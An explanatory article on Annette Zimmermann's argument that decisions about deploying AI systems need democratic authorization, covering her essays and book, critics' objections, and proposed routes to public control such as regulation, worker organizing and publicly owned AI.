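# Annette Zimmermann on democratic authority over decisions in AI development

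## The project and what "democratizing AI" means

Annette Zimmermann is a political philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on artificial intelligence and democratic theory. Zimmermann argues that deciding which AI systems to put into use, when and how is a political act, and that the public should therefore control such decisions. A small number of companies now make these decisions for the most advanced systems. Zimmermann completed a doctorate at Oxford in 2018, then held a postdoctoral post at Princeton until 2020 and a lectureship at the University of York until 2022, according to *Dr. Annette Zimmermann*, a profile page from the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre where Zimmermann was later a guest. Zimmermann has advised UNESCO, the OECD and the UK Parliament, among other bodies, according to the conference organisers' profile, re:publica's *Annette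 Zimmermann*. Manchester University Press published Zimmermann's first book, *Democratizing AI*, in 2026.

Much of the argument depends on the concept of "deployment", which means putting an AI system into use. Deployment includes decisions about whether, when, where and at what scale to use the system. OpenAI deployed ChatGPT when it opened the chatbot to the public in November 2022. A police force deploys face recognition when it starts running the software on its camera footage. Building a system is a separate step, since a company can train a model and never release it.

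### From unjust algorithms to the pace of release

Zimmermann's earlier research at Princeton, titled "The Algorithmic Is Political", examined how biased or opaque algorithms spread risk and uncertainty unequally and how this affects equality and justice, according to Stanford HAI's *Annette Zimmermann*. Harvard's Carr Center later announced a book of the same name, in which Zimmermann would argue against the view that AI is value neutral. In October 2025, the University of Bayreuth's *Welcome Annette Zimmermann!* reported that Zimmermann had just finished *Democratizing AI* and was now writing *The Algorithmic Is Political*.

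The first widely read product of this research was "Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice", an essay in *Boston Review* that Zimmermann wrote with Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim. It won a 2020 prize for early-career essays, and the Hastings Center's announcement, *Award-Winning Essay*, quotes its main example. Police departments feed records of past crime into software that forecasts where crime will happen next. In the years those records cover, police watched Black, Indigenous and Latinx neighbourhoods more closely than others, so the forecasts reproduce the imbalance. Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim concluded that the problem is moral and political as well as technical, and that citizens cannot leave it to developers and companies. They also raised the possibility that some systems should not be used at all, "no matter how much we can optimize them".

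Zimmermann took up that last thought in "Stop Building Bad AI", a 2021 essay for the same magazine. Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* summarizes the essay as a demand to think "not just about profit or performance, but above all about purpose". *The algorithmic is political* (2024), a published conversation between Zimmermann and the magazine's editor Matt Lord, expands on the essay. It criticizes the assumption that steadily deploying and improving AI tools will eventually benefit everyone.

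Zimmermann's reasoning is clearest in a 2021 Princeton Engineering podcast interview, *When It's Best to Let A.I. Go Unused*, where the central case is face recognition in policing. The software made more errors on Black faces than on white ones, and several American cities banned police from using it. The obvious alternative to a ban is to fix the software. On Zimmermann's account, Google attributed the problem to a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the data and hired a subcontractor to collect more. The subcontractor's staff approached Black and homeless people in cities such as Los Angeles and Atlanta, offered them five-dollar gift cards, presented the task as a "selfie game" and denied that they were recording faces. The attempt to make the tool fairer therefore exploited the same people it had already burdened. Zimmermann concludes that police should not use such software for now. A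 better way of improving it would not be enough, because society would also have to make policing and criminal justice fairer.

Taken alone, the gift-card story shows only that one company's contractor collected data dishonestly. Another company could ask for consent and pay properly. Zimmermann makes two further arguments that do not depend on it. The first is that even a tool that works well speeds up whatever institution adopts it, so in an unjust system of policing it spreads the injustice faster. The second is that using a tool can cause what philosophers call expressive harm, the damage a practice does through the message it sends. Zimmermann's example is a tool by Stanford researchers that purported to read sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if it were accurate, using it would lend support to the old pseudoscientific idea that a face reveals a person's character.

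The same interview contains a case that points towards the later work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government cancelled final school exams and let an algorithm assign grades. The algorithm lowered about 40 percent of the grades, some from an A to a fail, and served students at rapidly improving schools especially badly because it relied on the schools' older results. Teenagers protested in the streets, but they could do so only after they had their grades. In their essay, Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim had already distinguished ex post questions, about who answers for a system once it is running, from ex ante questions, such as whether to use AI in a given area at all. They held that accountability afterwards means little unless the public can first ask the ex ante questions.

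By 2023 Zimmermann's emphasis had moved from the system to the people who make decisions about it. At that year's conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in Montreal, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Zimmermann gave a keynote listed in AIES's *Keynotes and panelists* (2023) as "The Generative AI Deployment Rush: How to Democratize the Politics of Pace". Speaking on the same theme to *L&S Magazine*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison publication, Zimmermann said the problem was that a very small group could "unilaterally make deployment decisions" while citizens and governments had to catch up. Zimmermann was more precise in the abstract of a September 2024 talk, also called *Democratizing AI*, observing that companies that once resisted all regulation had begun to propose some, but still chose how and when to release their most advanced systems, so everyone else could only react.

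The complaint about pace differs from the one in the Boston Review essays. The objection in those essays depended on a defect, such as biased data or a pointless or sinister purpose, so repairing the defect would answer at least part of it. The complaint about pace concerns who made the choice, so it applies equally to a chatbot that works well and that most people like. It therefore applies to many more systems, and it needs a different defence, because evidence of harm from particular tools is no longer enough to establish it.

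The book adds a programme, which Zimmermann's publisher describes as a "playbook" for bringing AI under public control that combines regulation from above with civic participation from below. *Democratizing AI* is part of the Critical Powers series and is structured as a debate. Zimmermann's lead essay has seven chapters: Hype, Progress, Risk, Agendas, Strategies, Democracy and Future. Responses follow from Chiara Cordelli, Nadia Urbinati, Allison Stanger, Regina Kreide and Mathias Risse, with a sixth written jointly by Ritwik Agrawal and Thomas Christiano. Zimmermann's reply closes the 264-page volume. Early notices, including a bookshop listing, gave 5 May 2026 as the publication date, but later listings, including the distributor's page and a German bookseller's, give 25 August 2026, which is the date to use.

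### Four meanings of one phrase

Technology companies were talking about "democratizing AI" years before the book, but they mostly meant something else. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguished four meanings of the phrase.

Democratizing the *use* of AI means making tools cheap and easy enough for many people to use. Microsoft, for example, promised to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all". Democratizing *development* means enabling more people to build and modify AI systems. More than 1,000 volunteers, for instance, developed BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages, over the course of a year. Democratizing *profits* means spreading the money made from AI, for instance through taxes or the proposed Windfall Clause. Under that clause, a firm would bind itself to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they ever exceeded a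 set share of the world's economic output, such as 1 percent. Democratizing *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about whether and how AI should be used, developed and shared, and by whom.

Democratizing the governance of AI can conflict with democratizing its use and development. For example, access to an AI system that searches for new medicines would greatly benefit pharmaceutical researchers but hardly anyone else, and a user with bad intentions could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. If citizens voted to license the system to a few laboratories and keep it from everyone else, they would democratize its governance by restricting its use and development.

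Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to download and alter. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, defended openness by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology. Seger and colleagues remark that he was not commenting on who should make a decision as high-stakes as the release, which Stability AI had made itself.

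Seger and colleagues give governance priority over the rest. They think wider access is good only where it matches the interests and values of the people it will affect, and that governance is how a society finds that out. They would prefer a plainer phrase, such as "broad accessibility", for the mere spreading of tools. The ranking is persuasive for dangerous systems, but less obviously right for something like a chatbot that helps a person with little schooling write a formal complaint, which is one of their own examples of a benefit. A majority could vote to restrict that as well, and the person would have reason to object. Their view leaves room for this objection, since they count constitutional protections for minorities among democratic processes, but governance then cannot simply be whatever most people want.

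Their advice about wording has had little effect on research papers. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75 percent of the machine learning and language technology papers that spoke of democratization did not state its goal. When papers did state a goal, it was mostly wider access and use, particularly for people without expertise. Ting-an Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, also calls the notion elusive, and adds that scholars have not explored enough how far it would help against algorithmic injustice, the problem Zimmermann started with.

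Zimmermann uses "democratizing AI" to mean governing AI democratically, and rejects using it to mean widening access. In the abstract of a May 2026 talk, *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, Zimmermann writes that generative AI may be "at our fingertips" without being "in our hands". For example, a person can use a chatbot every day and have no say in what its maker builds next. Zimmermann's term "broligarchs" refers to the small, largely American group that deploys AI.

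Zimmermann also asks for more than the governance sense requires. Seger and colleagues speak of *influence* over decisions, and they include cases in which a company sets up the process, such as Meta's deliberative panels with members of the public. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) even makes a business case for such arrangements, on the grounds that they cost a company less than forced reorganization or lost public trust. Zimmermann speaks of *control*, and a panel has influence at most if the company convenes it, picks its question and remains free to ignore its answer. Zimmermann also wants the public involved earlier. *How to really democratize AI*, an essay Zimmermann wrote for a Berlin journalism centre, defines the aim as real opportunities for the public to shape AI's direction, "not just after tools are built and deployed, but much earlier".

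The playbook also includes other senses of "democratizing AI". It calls for investment in publicly owned open-source AI, which would open up development as a means to public control. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) lists disagreement about what the phrase means as one of two core unsolved problems.

### Legitimacy, procedure and the agenda

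Zimmermann's standard for judging who decides about AI is democratic legitimacy. A decision is legitimate in this sense when, through fair procedures, the people it binds or affects either made it themselves or can hold those who made it to account. A legitimate decision can still be wrong. A town that votes to close its library may be making a mistake, but the vote gives residents who wanted to keep it a reason to accept the result that they would not have if someone without authority had closed it. Seger and colleagues similarly describe legitimacy as acceptance that the process was fair and well considered, whether or not everyone likes the outcome. Their version depends on what people in fact accept, but in political philosophy the word usually means something more demanding, because people can come to accept an unfair process out of habit or resignation.

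Proceduralism is the view that legitimacy depends on how a decision was made, and not only on its results. For example, San Francisco passed an ordinance banning its police from using face recognition. In the summer of 2020, Amazon and IBM announced that they would voluntarily stop supplying the technology to police until there was proper regulation. The two measures might have had the same effect on someone walking down the street, but a proceduralist sees an important difference, because residents can vote out a city council that lifts the ban, while a company can end its own moratorium whenever it likes. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI*, an essay that shares the book's title, makes the general point that the heart of democracy is a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern. The publisher calls Zimmermann's own position "risk-sensitive moderate proceduralism".

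A fair vote gives the public little control, though, if someone else has already chosen the question. Agenda-setting power is the power to determine which questions and options come up for decision. Zimmermann's example in the journalism essay is software from the American company Palantir, which police in several German states use under local names, including HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria. Zimmermann objects that the public has barely debated whether it wants a foreign company inside its security infrastructure, or whether there are workable alternatives. Elected governments bought this software, so the objection is that officials closed the deal before the question had properly reached the public, not that a company acted alone. Zimmermann had already raised this concern in the essay with Di Rosa and Kim, where they called changing the democratic agenda "a prerequisite to tackling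 algorithmic injustice, not just one policy goal among many".

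## Why decisions about AI would need democratic authority

Zimmermann's argument starts from a mismatch between the people who decide about AI and the people who live with the results. Zimmermann has made it piece by piece, in talks, interviews and essays. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A few companies decide which advanced AI systems to deploy, when and how.
2. These decisions expose a great many other people to risk.
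3. Citizens and governments can react only after the companies have decided.
4. The decisions involve contested values as well as technical facts.
5. When a few people make decisions that involve contested values and expose many others to risk, they need authorization in advance from the people at risk, or from representatives who answer to them.
6. Decisions to deploy advanced AI therefore need democratic authorization, which they now lack.

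Premises 1 to 4 stay close to Zimmermann's own words. Premises 1 and 3 come from the abstract of the September 2024 talk, where Zimmermann wrote of companies' "brute ability to choose how and when to deploy" AI. A small group holds the power, wealth and information while "AI-related risks are widely dispersed", according to *#rp26 speaker Annette Zimmermann*, re:publica's announcement of a 2026 talk. The publisher's description of Zimmermann's book calls this imbalance a "democratic legitimacy deficit". On values, Zimmermann told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper in Madison, that the issues AI raises are "normative questions, not just empirical questions".

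Premise 5 is a reconstruction, and the argument depends mostly on it. Someone could accept that companies make risky, value-laden decisions and still hold that a company's owners are entitled to make them. Zimmermann comes closest to stating the premise in the same newspaper interview, wishing that only people "democratically authorized in a direct way" would make really important judgment calls.

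### ChatGPT and the pace of release

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits the premises. OpenAI chose the date and the scale. The chatbot threw universities, graphic design and journalism into confusion, as L&S Magazine described it, and other companies rushed out their own tools. A lecturer who had set take-home essays that term had no say in when the tool arrived, and neither did the lecturer's university or government. Reasonable people disagree about whether the chatbot's usefulness justified the disruption or schools should have had a year to prepare, and no test of the software could settle that. *Deciding who decides* (2023), an attendee's report on Zimmermann's Montreal keynote, concludes that how companies deploy AI shows who has the power to decide.

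The objection would also have applied to a slower release. Some developers now offer their most advanced systems only to selected companies, and *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, lists this restriction among the reasons for concern about concentrated power. Zimmermann's premises support that view. Withholding a system, or choosing who gets it first, is also a deployment decision, and a cautious company still makes it alone. A fast release would have been legitimate if the public had voted for it, though no less risky.

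### Later regulation and "democratic values"

Zimmermann does not dismiss regulation, and told Wisconsin Public Radio of deep concern about a "heavy handed blanket ban" on efforts by American states to regulate AI. But a rule made after release comes too late to decide whether the system should be released at all. Once millions of people rely on a chatbot at work, a legislature can still demand warnings or age limits, but withdrawing the tool would disrupt their work. By releasing it, the company has in effect set the agenda and left the legislature to choose among the remaining options.

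This explains why late rules fall short, but a parliament can also legislate early and bind systems that nobody has built yet. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that even early legislation is not enough. They are replying to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), among other objections, that democratic states already make further democratization redundant. Suppose a law permits only generative AI that watermarks its output. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that passing this law is not a democratic decision to let firms replace their translators with watermarked AI. They want a further democratic decision where a system has a dominating influence on people's lives and no law specifically allows it.

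That standard is very demanding, because laws rarely list everything they permit, and a parliament may leave translators' jobs to the market on purpose. Wielinga and Buijsman need a way to tell deliberate omissions from oversights, since only oversights leave people without a say.

In the Berlin journalism essay, Zimmermann objects to large technology firms that claim legitimacy by calling themselves "aligned with democratic values" simply because they operate in countries with democratic procedures. Having its head office in a democracy does not give an AI company a mandate from voters, any more than it gives one to a bank. A company might make a better claim by finding out what the public values and building its products accordingly. Zimmermann's earlier paper *Economic Participation Rights and the All-Affected principle* (2017) suggests a reply. Zimmermann observes there that if only results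 mattered, a benevolent dictator could protect everyone's important interests. The dictator's subjects would still lack a fair procedure for having those interests considered. A well-meaning company leaves the public in a similar position as long as the public cannot overrule it.

### Data centres in Wisconsin

Zimmermann has applied the same reasoning to data centres. Wisconsin was on the shortlist for Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Zimmermann told The Badger Herald that data centres on or near tribal land could cause environmental damage that spreads to surrounding areas. Zimmermann also criticized the "deep entanglement" of the technology industry with elected representatives, and said that citizens' views on rapid AI development are poorly understood because of a lack of democratic legitimacy.

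Zimmermann was more favourable towards AI data centres in Wisconsin in a PBS Wisconsin interview, *Annette Zimmermann on AI data centers, jobs and the economy* (McCauley, 2025). Data centres need large amounts of water for cooling, and companies often put their own needs ahead of fair access to it. But cooling takes fewer resources in Wisconsin than in Texas, and the centres might bring secure, well-paid jobs that do not require a doctorate. Zimmermann thought the centres could be "a win-win", but warned that nobody could predict whether the companies would act ethically, because their power "remains largely unchecked". The concern about legitimacy therefore remains even if the project benefits the region.

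Events since then support the complaint about secrecy but count against the claim that citizens can only react afterwards. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* reports that developers often prepare data-centre projects out of public view. But the village of DeForest dropped one after public opposition (Wisconsin Watch, 2026). Nationally, local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of AI infrastructure projects, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026).

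A data centre needs land, and usually permission from a local authority, so residents can put pressure on a village board before it is built. OpenAI needed no comparable permission to release ChatGPT. The Wisconsin case weakens premise 3 as a general statement about AI, but it also suggests that requiring companies to get permission first can give the public real power. An elected body does not guarantee that power, however. UpNorthNews reports that 70 percent of respondents in a Marquette Law School poll thought data centres brought more costs than benefits, while Republicans in the state legislature blocked a bill to strengthen oversight.

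### Better outcomes, legitimacy and equal relations

Wielinga and Buijsman distinguish three reasons for giving the public a say. One is that public involvement leads to *better outcomes*, such as systems that suit their users and do less harm. The weakness of this argument is that it makes democracy dispensable, because if a panel of engineers produced better systems than the public did, it would support leaving decisions to them.

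Another answer is that AI is political, so decisions about it need democratic authority to be legitimate, whether or not they turn out well. Wielinga and Buijsman place the 2020 essay by Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim among the works that give this answer. They complain that such work focuses on how to democratize AI, in this case through collective deliberation, and doesn't develop the reasons for doing so enough.

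They prefer an answer based on equal relations between people. They take the idea of domination from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young: some people can determine the conditions under which others act, while those others have no such power in return. The algorithms behind social media and search engines shape what millions of people read and how they deal with each other, yet those people have little control over the companies that run them. Democratic control would give people power over the companies in return. It would have to include groups that a majority might ignore, and decision-makers would have to take those groups' views seriously.

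Wielinga and Buijsman support this with a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer. They did think it fairer when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and change the result, even though 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Being heard seems to have mattered to the participants. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that people may instead have discovered, by trying the alternatives, that the original division was the best available. Either way, the experiment measured whether people felt fairly treated, which is weaker evidence about whether the procedure was fair.

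Zimmermann argues mainly from legitimacy, but the 2017 paper draws on all three grounds. It gives three reasons why excluding affected people from a decision wrongs them. The excluded cannot force others to consider their interests, they are not publicly recognized as equals, and the people who decide deliberate less well because they know less about what the excluded want. The complaint about missing reasons is therefore fair as applied to the 2020 essay, but not to Zimmermann's work as a whole.

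The publisher calls Zimmermann's view "risk-sensitive moderate proceduralism" but does not define the term. A strict proceduralist thinks that legitimacy requires only a fair procedure, so a moderate one presumably gives results some weight too. The 2017 paper similarly holds that fair participation is necessary but cannot guarantee just results. "Risk-sensitive" most naturally means that the demand for public control grows with the risk a decision imposes, so a powerful new model might need authorization where a new spelling checker would not. The catalogue description of Zimmermann's book adds that the view acknowledges the deeper problems of capitalism, inequality and democratic fatigue, which better procedures for AI would presumably leave in place.

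### What sets AI apart from other products

Companies often make decisions that affect people who had no part in them. Smartphones changed childhood, and online shops drew customers away from high streets, without a public vote on either. If premise 5 covers all such decisions, it implies that much of the economy should be under public control.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley raises a version of this worry without naming Zimmermann. Masley thinks it would be obviously wrong to ban a product because half the population hates it, when a quarter likes it and the rest do not care, and notes that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. Similarly, if residents of a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim voted on everything built there, the Muslims would probably never get a mosque. Masley also doubts that data centres burden their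 neighbours more than ordinary industry does. If they do not, Wisconsin would be a poor example of anything special about AI.

Yet Masley accepts public control where AI could help people build dangerous weapons or concentrate economic power in a few laboratories. People have a right to a say in whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and Masley sees some risks from AI in the same way. So Masley and Zimmermann disagree about how many AI decisions the public has a right to a say in.

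Premise 5 applies to any product that puts many people at serious risk without their agreement, not only to AI. Societies already require advance permission for some of these products. A drug company, for example, generally cannot sell a new medicine until a public regulator has approved it. The best reply to the objection is to accept this and say that the most powerful AI systems should be classed with medicines rather than smartphones. This reply narrows the argument, because a photo filter or a transcription tool would need no special authorization. It also requires a way to measure risk before release, which is difficult for a general-purpose system that people use in ways its maker did not foresee.

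### Who counts as the public

People around the world use ChatGPT, but only Americans elect the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI. If the public means American citizens, most of the people affected have no say. Zimmermann's 2017 paper addresses this kind of problem with the all-affected principle, under which a state should give a say to everyone whose interests its decisions affect in a morally significant way, whether or not they are citizens.

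Zimmermann limits the principle to interests in wellbeing and autonomy, meaning roughly the ability to meet one's basic needs and to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life. Mere preferences do not count, so disliking chatbots would not entitle anyone to a vote on them. The principle also gives people a say only in the decisions that affect them. A person in Nairobi, for example, might gain a voice in a decision about one AI system without gaining a vote in American elections.

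That voice need not be a vote. Zimmermann argues that the principle can also require economic participation rights, such as the right to strike, to boycott a company or to help decide how a local authority spends its budget. Towns on either side of a border, for instance, could run a joint budget for protecting their shared environment. Zimmermann acknowledges that the effects of a boycott are hard to trace, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for them. Zimmermann therefore holds that people who use such rights must be ready to justify themselves publicly, and must not use them unjustly, for example by boycotting a company because gay people run it.

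Applying this to AI companies requires further argument, because the paper is about decisions by states. It says that people are relevantly affected when a state coerces them or could do so at will, when it exploits them, or when they take part in a cooperative project with it. The people who received five-dollar gift cards for pictures of their faces plausibly count as exploited, though by a company. A translator in another country who loses work because of a new AI system does not clearly meet any of these conditions. Zimmermann treats each condition as sufficient and does not rule out others, so exposure to serious risk could also count. The translator would then have a claim to a say, but so would a large part of the world's population whenever a company released a major system.

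It can be hard to establish who is affected by a decision about AI, as Zimmermann's comments on Uruguay show. Zimmermann told The Badger Herald that Google's data-centre project there coincided in 2023 with the country's worst drought in 75 years, and that people without clean water protested in the streets, "just so that American companies could innovate". The timing does not show how much of the shortage, if any, Google caused. But Uruguayans had an interest in how much water the project would use, and under the all-affected principle that interest can count before anyone has suffered harm.

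### Expertise, the AI race and bad decisions

Zimmermann argues in the journalism essay that technical expertise is not the only kind a society needs. Questions such as who owns the data and what counts as progress also call for judgments about values, which citizens can make without becoming AI experts. This is a reply to the many people who would leave these decisions to companies because they think only companies have the necessary technical knowledge. The argument is effective against the claim that engineers should settle everything, but weaker where facts and values are hard to separate. Before citizens can decide whether a risk is acceptable, someone has to estimate it, and the company that built the system usually has the best information. Public control would therefore depend on getting that information from the company and having someone independent check it.

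A related claim is that only private firms have the resources and speed to win an AI race against undemocratic countries. Zimmermann wants officials to question the idea of a race. In Europe, fear of falling behind has led to attempts to build local versions of OpenAI or Google, and Zimmermann doubts that copying them is the best option. That may be good advice for Europe, but it does not address what a government should do if an authoritarian rival is about to gain a dangerous lead. A stronger reply is that even if speed is essential, companies need not decide alone, because a democratic government can authorize an urgent programme, as governments do in wartime. Authorization would take time, though, and a defender of the race argument could say that even a short delay is too dangerous.

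Finally, critics say that democracies decide badly. Voters fall for misinformation, ignore experts and change their minds, and legislatures are slow. Zimmermann grants most of this, but answers that control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse, and that democracy's faults are a reason to repair it. Zimmermann attributes many of these faults to weak newsrooms and underfunded activist groups, which leave citizens without the facts they need. Zimmermann considers the separate claim that public control is unattainable fatalistic, and holds that believing it helps make it true.

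The comparison with corporate boards needs more support than the essay gives it. If "worse" means that companies produce worse results, Zimmermann needs to provide evidence, and some of Zimmermann's examples are evidence against the claim. Elected governments were responsible for both the British grading algorithm and the German states' use of Palantir's software. If "worse" means less legitimate, proceduralism makes the claim easier to defend, but a critic who thinks democracies would make catastrophic mistakes with AI may not think that is enough.

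## How the public could gain control

Zimmermann's publisher lists four strategies in the book's "playbook": regulation from above, civic participation by "informed sub-constituencies", stronger unions for tech workers, and investment in publicly owned open-source AI. In the Berlin journalism essay, Zimmermann adds a role for journalists and activists. The strategies differ in who acts and how early, which affects how much power the public would gain to set the agenda.

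### Regulation from above

Only a legislature can require every company to get permission before training or releasing a system, so that a release can be refused before it happens. But lawmakers depend on companies for information, companies lobby them, and passing a law can take longer than building a model.

Dividing the work is one way to deal with the slowness. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem*, which discusses how governments buy AI, suggests that elected representatives set broad limits and that standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. How democratic this would be depends on the limits. A legislature that merely told the experts to keep AI "safe" would leave them to make the value judgment about which risks are worth taking.

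Zimmermann's concern with who sets the agenda is also relevant to a bill that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, circulated in the US Congress in 2026, although this application is not Zimmermann's own. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that the draft would allow models to be released by default, and the government could block one only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A regulator who expected a model to put a million people out of work could not block it for that reason, because the law would already have limited the grounds to catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws, which could stop state legislatures from taking up the questions it left out. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A narrower clause would return some questions to the states,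 but the federal government would still have to meet the same burden of proof.

In the bill's defence, Anthropic cannot pass laws, and Congress could amend or reject the draft. Congress also already had a bill that safety advocates considered stronger. If Congress openly debated Anthropic's version and passed it, elected representatives would have authorized release as the default, and a proceduralist would have to give that some weight. The secrecy is harder to defend, since the company was proposing terms to lawmakers before voters knew the terms.

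### Participation by smaller groups

The publisher does not define "informed sub-constituencies", but the phrase probably means smaller groups within the public that learn about an issue in depth, such as the nurses and patients of a hospital that is thinking of buying a diagnostic system. Such a group could act before the hospital signs a contract and propose options that neither the hospital nor the seller had considered. But whoever chooses the members could pick people likely to agree with them, and the group could protect its own interests at everyone else's expense. Translators, for instance, might vote to restrict software that recent immigrants rely on.

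Zimmermann's May 2026 talk at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, was about "democratic innovations", meaning new ways of making decisions "beyond voting or endless deliberation". Zimmermann promises concrete examples in the abstract but names none there. One possible example is the shared local budget from the 2017 paper. A city could let residents choose between spending on face recognition and on better street lighting. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposes a broader idea called "plural governance", which relies on organizations outside both the state and the market working in partnership with governments and businesses. Neither idea yet provides a procedure for deciding whether a company may release a new model.

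How much power participants gain depends on what happens to their answer. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six "Democracy Levels" by how much of a decision an organization has handed over. Governments can use the levels too, but the table applies them to a company.

| Level | What the public process does | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The whole decision |
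| L1 | Gives advice when the company asks for it | The choice of question, and freedom to interpret the advice |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | The choice of question, and a veto under rules fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The choice of question, and of whether to ask at all |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition occurs, such as the planned release of a model | Control over how the arrangement works |
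| L5 | Also decides when and how to use public processes | Nothing within the area it has handed over |

The best-known company experiments are near the bottom of the scale. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic then removed duplicates, reworded some of the principles and trained a research model on them. It also used one clause in training a model that it deployed. Ovadya and colleagues say that this was "arguably" a step from L0 to L1. It could have been L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the principles, and L3 if it had bound itself to adopt them. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, also place Meta's Community Forums at L1. The forums aim for a representative group of participants but only inform the company's policies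 and products.

A body can also have power without being representative. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts, which puts it at L4 for those decisions, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

Even L3 would not satisfy Zimmermann's demand for control over the agenda. A company could bind itself to whatever a citizens' panel decided about its chatbot's tone and never ask the panel whether to release the chatbot. The public starts to gain agenda-setting power only at L4, where the planned release itself triggers a decision. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that companies consider democratic processes for such matters, including the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. They also warn against moving up the levels too fast, since a binding decision by badly informed or unrepresentative participants could be worse than advice. Himmelreich objects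 to participation partly because of the burdens it imposes.

### Workers

Employees of AI companies can act earlier than almost anyone else, because they know about a system while they are still building it and can refuse to build it. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organizers among American tech workers and found that they turned to collective action to improve their working conditions and to protest practices they considered unethical.

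The standard example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too* recounts that in 2018 Google employees circulated an open letter against the company's part in the project and asked pointed questions at company meetings, and that Google eventually announced it would not renew the contract. The employees made management reconsider a decision it had not planned to reopen. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. Stopping such a project would take organization across the industry, because a union at one company can only keep that company out of it.

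Workers also have no mandate from the public. If most voters wanted the drone programme, Google's engineers were obstructing a democratic decision, however good their reasons. A strong union would make a company's choices less unilateral, but it would answer to its members, not to everyone those choices put at risk.

People who work with AI, or compete with it, can organize too. In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. In *There's a model for democratizing AI*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that a better model is that year's strike by SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union. The actors won contract terms that require studios to get consent and pay for digital replicas of performers. They could hold up film production until the studios agreed, which a panel at L1 could not do.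 Striking works only for people whose work someone needs, so it does little for a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects.

### Publicly owned open-source AI

A government could also fund and own an AI system and publish its code for anyone to use. The public, through its representatives, would then have a say from the start in what to build, from which data and for what purpose. Social Europe's *Europe’s Digital Future Demands Public Ownership And Worker Control* makes a similar case for computing infrastructure, calling for European public clouds under democratic oversight and for worker-owned cloud services.

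Public ownership does not guarantee public control, because a ministry can run a system as secretively as a company can. A public model would give schools and hospitals a valuable alternative, but it would not stop anyone else from releasing a private one, and OpenAI could still choose its own release dates.

Open release is also in tension with the proposal's aim of public control. Once a government has published a model, people can copy and alter it, and no later vote can recall the copies. Public ownership without open release would leave the public with more control over the systems that Seger and colleagues think it may want to restrict.

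### Democratic intermediaries and the Palantir contracts

In the journalism essay, Zimmermann calls journalists and activists "democratic intermediaries". They not only speak for an existing public but also help a public form a considered judgment, by giving people the facts and keeping attention on an issue. They do not need to be politically neutral or have technical expertise. One task Zimmermann gives them is to expose deals between technology companies and public bodies. They can put a question on the agenda at any stage but cannot decide it, and they can do little about contracts they do not know about.

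Zimmermann's main example is German police using Palantir's software. The program, Gotham, searches and connects large police databases. Hesse was the first German state to buy it, and only afterwards passed the law that allowed its police to use it, according to *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026), an article on a German constitutional law site. A committee of the state parliament, the Hessischer Landtag, later reviewed files and questioned witnesses about the purchase.

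In February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court held that Hesse's 2018 law was incompatible with the constitution, and it struck down a similar law in Hamburg. The court demanded tighter limits on automated analysis of police data but did not forbid it. Legislatures across Germany responded with a wave of new laws permitting such analysis, and the court has already received complaints against two of them, as Bäuerle reports. The civil rights group GFF filed one complaint, against Bavaria, according to heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*. Activists have therefore won real constraints, but each time only after the state had acted.

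Bavaria's contract made early scrutiny harder elsewhere. According to the Bavarian parliament, a clause in the contract lets the federal government and every state police force order the software without running their own procurement procedure. Each state still decides whether to order. But competitors, journalists and legislators normally find out about a purchase and can compare alternatives when there is a tender, and a state that uses the clause can skip it.

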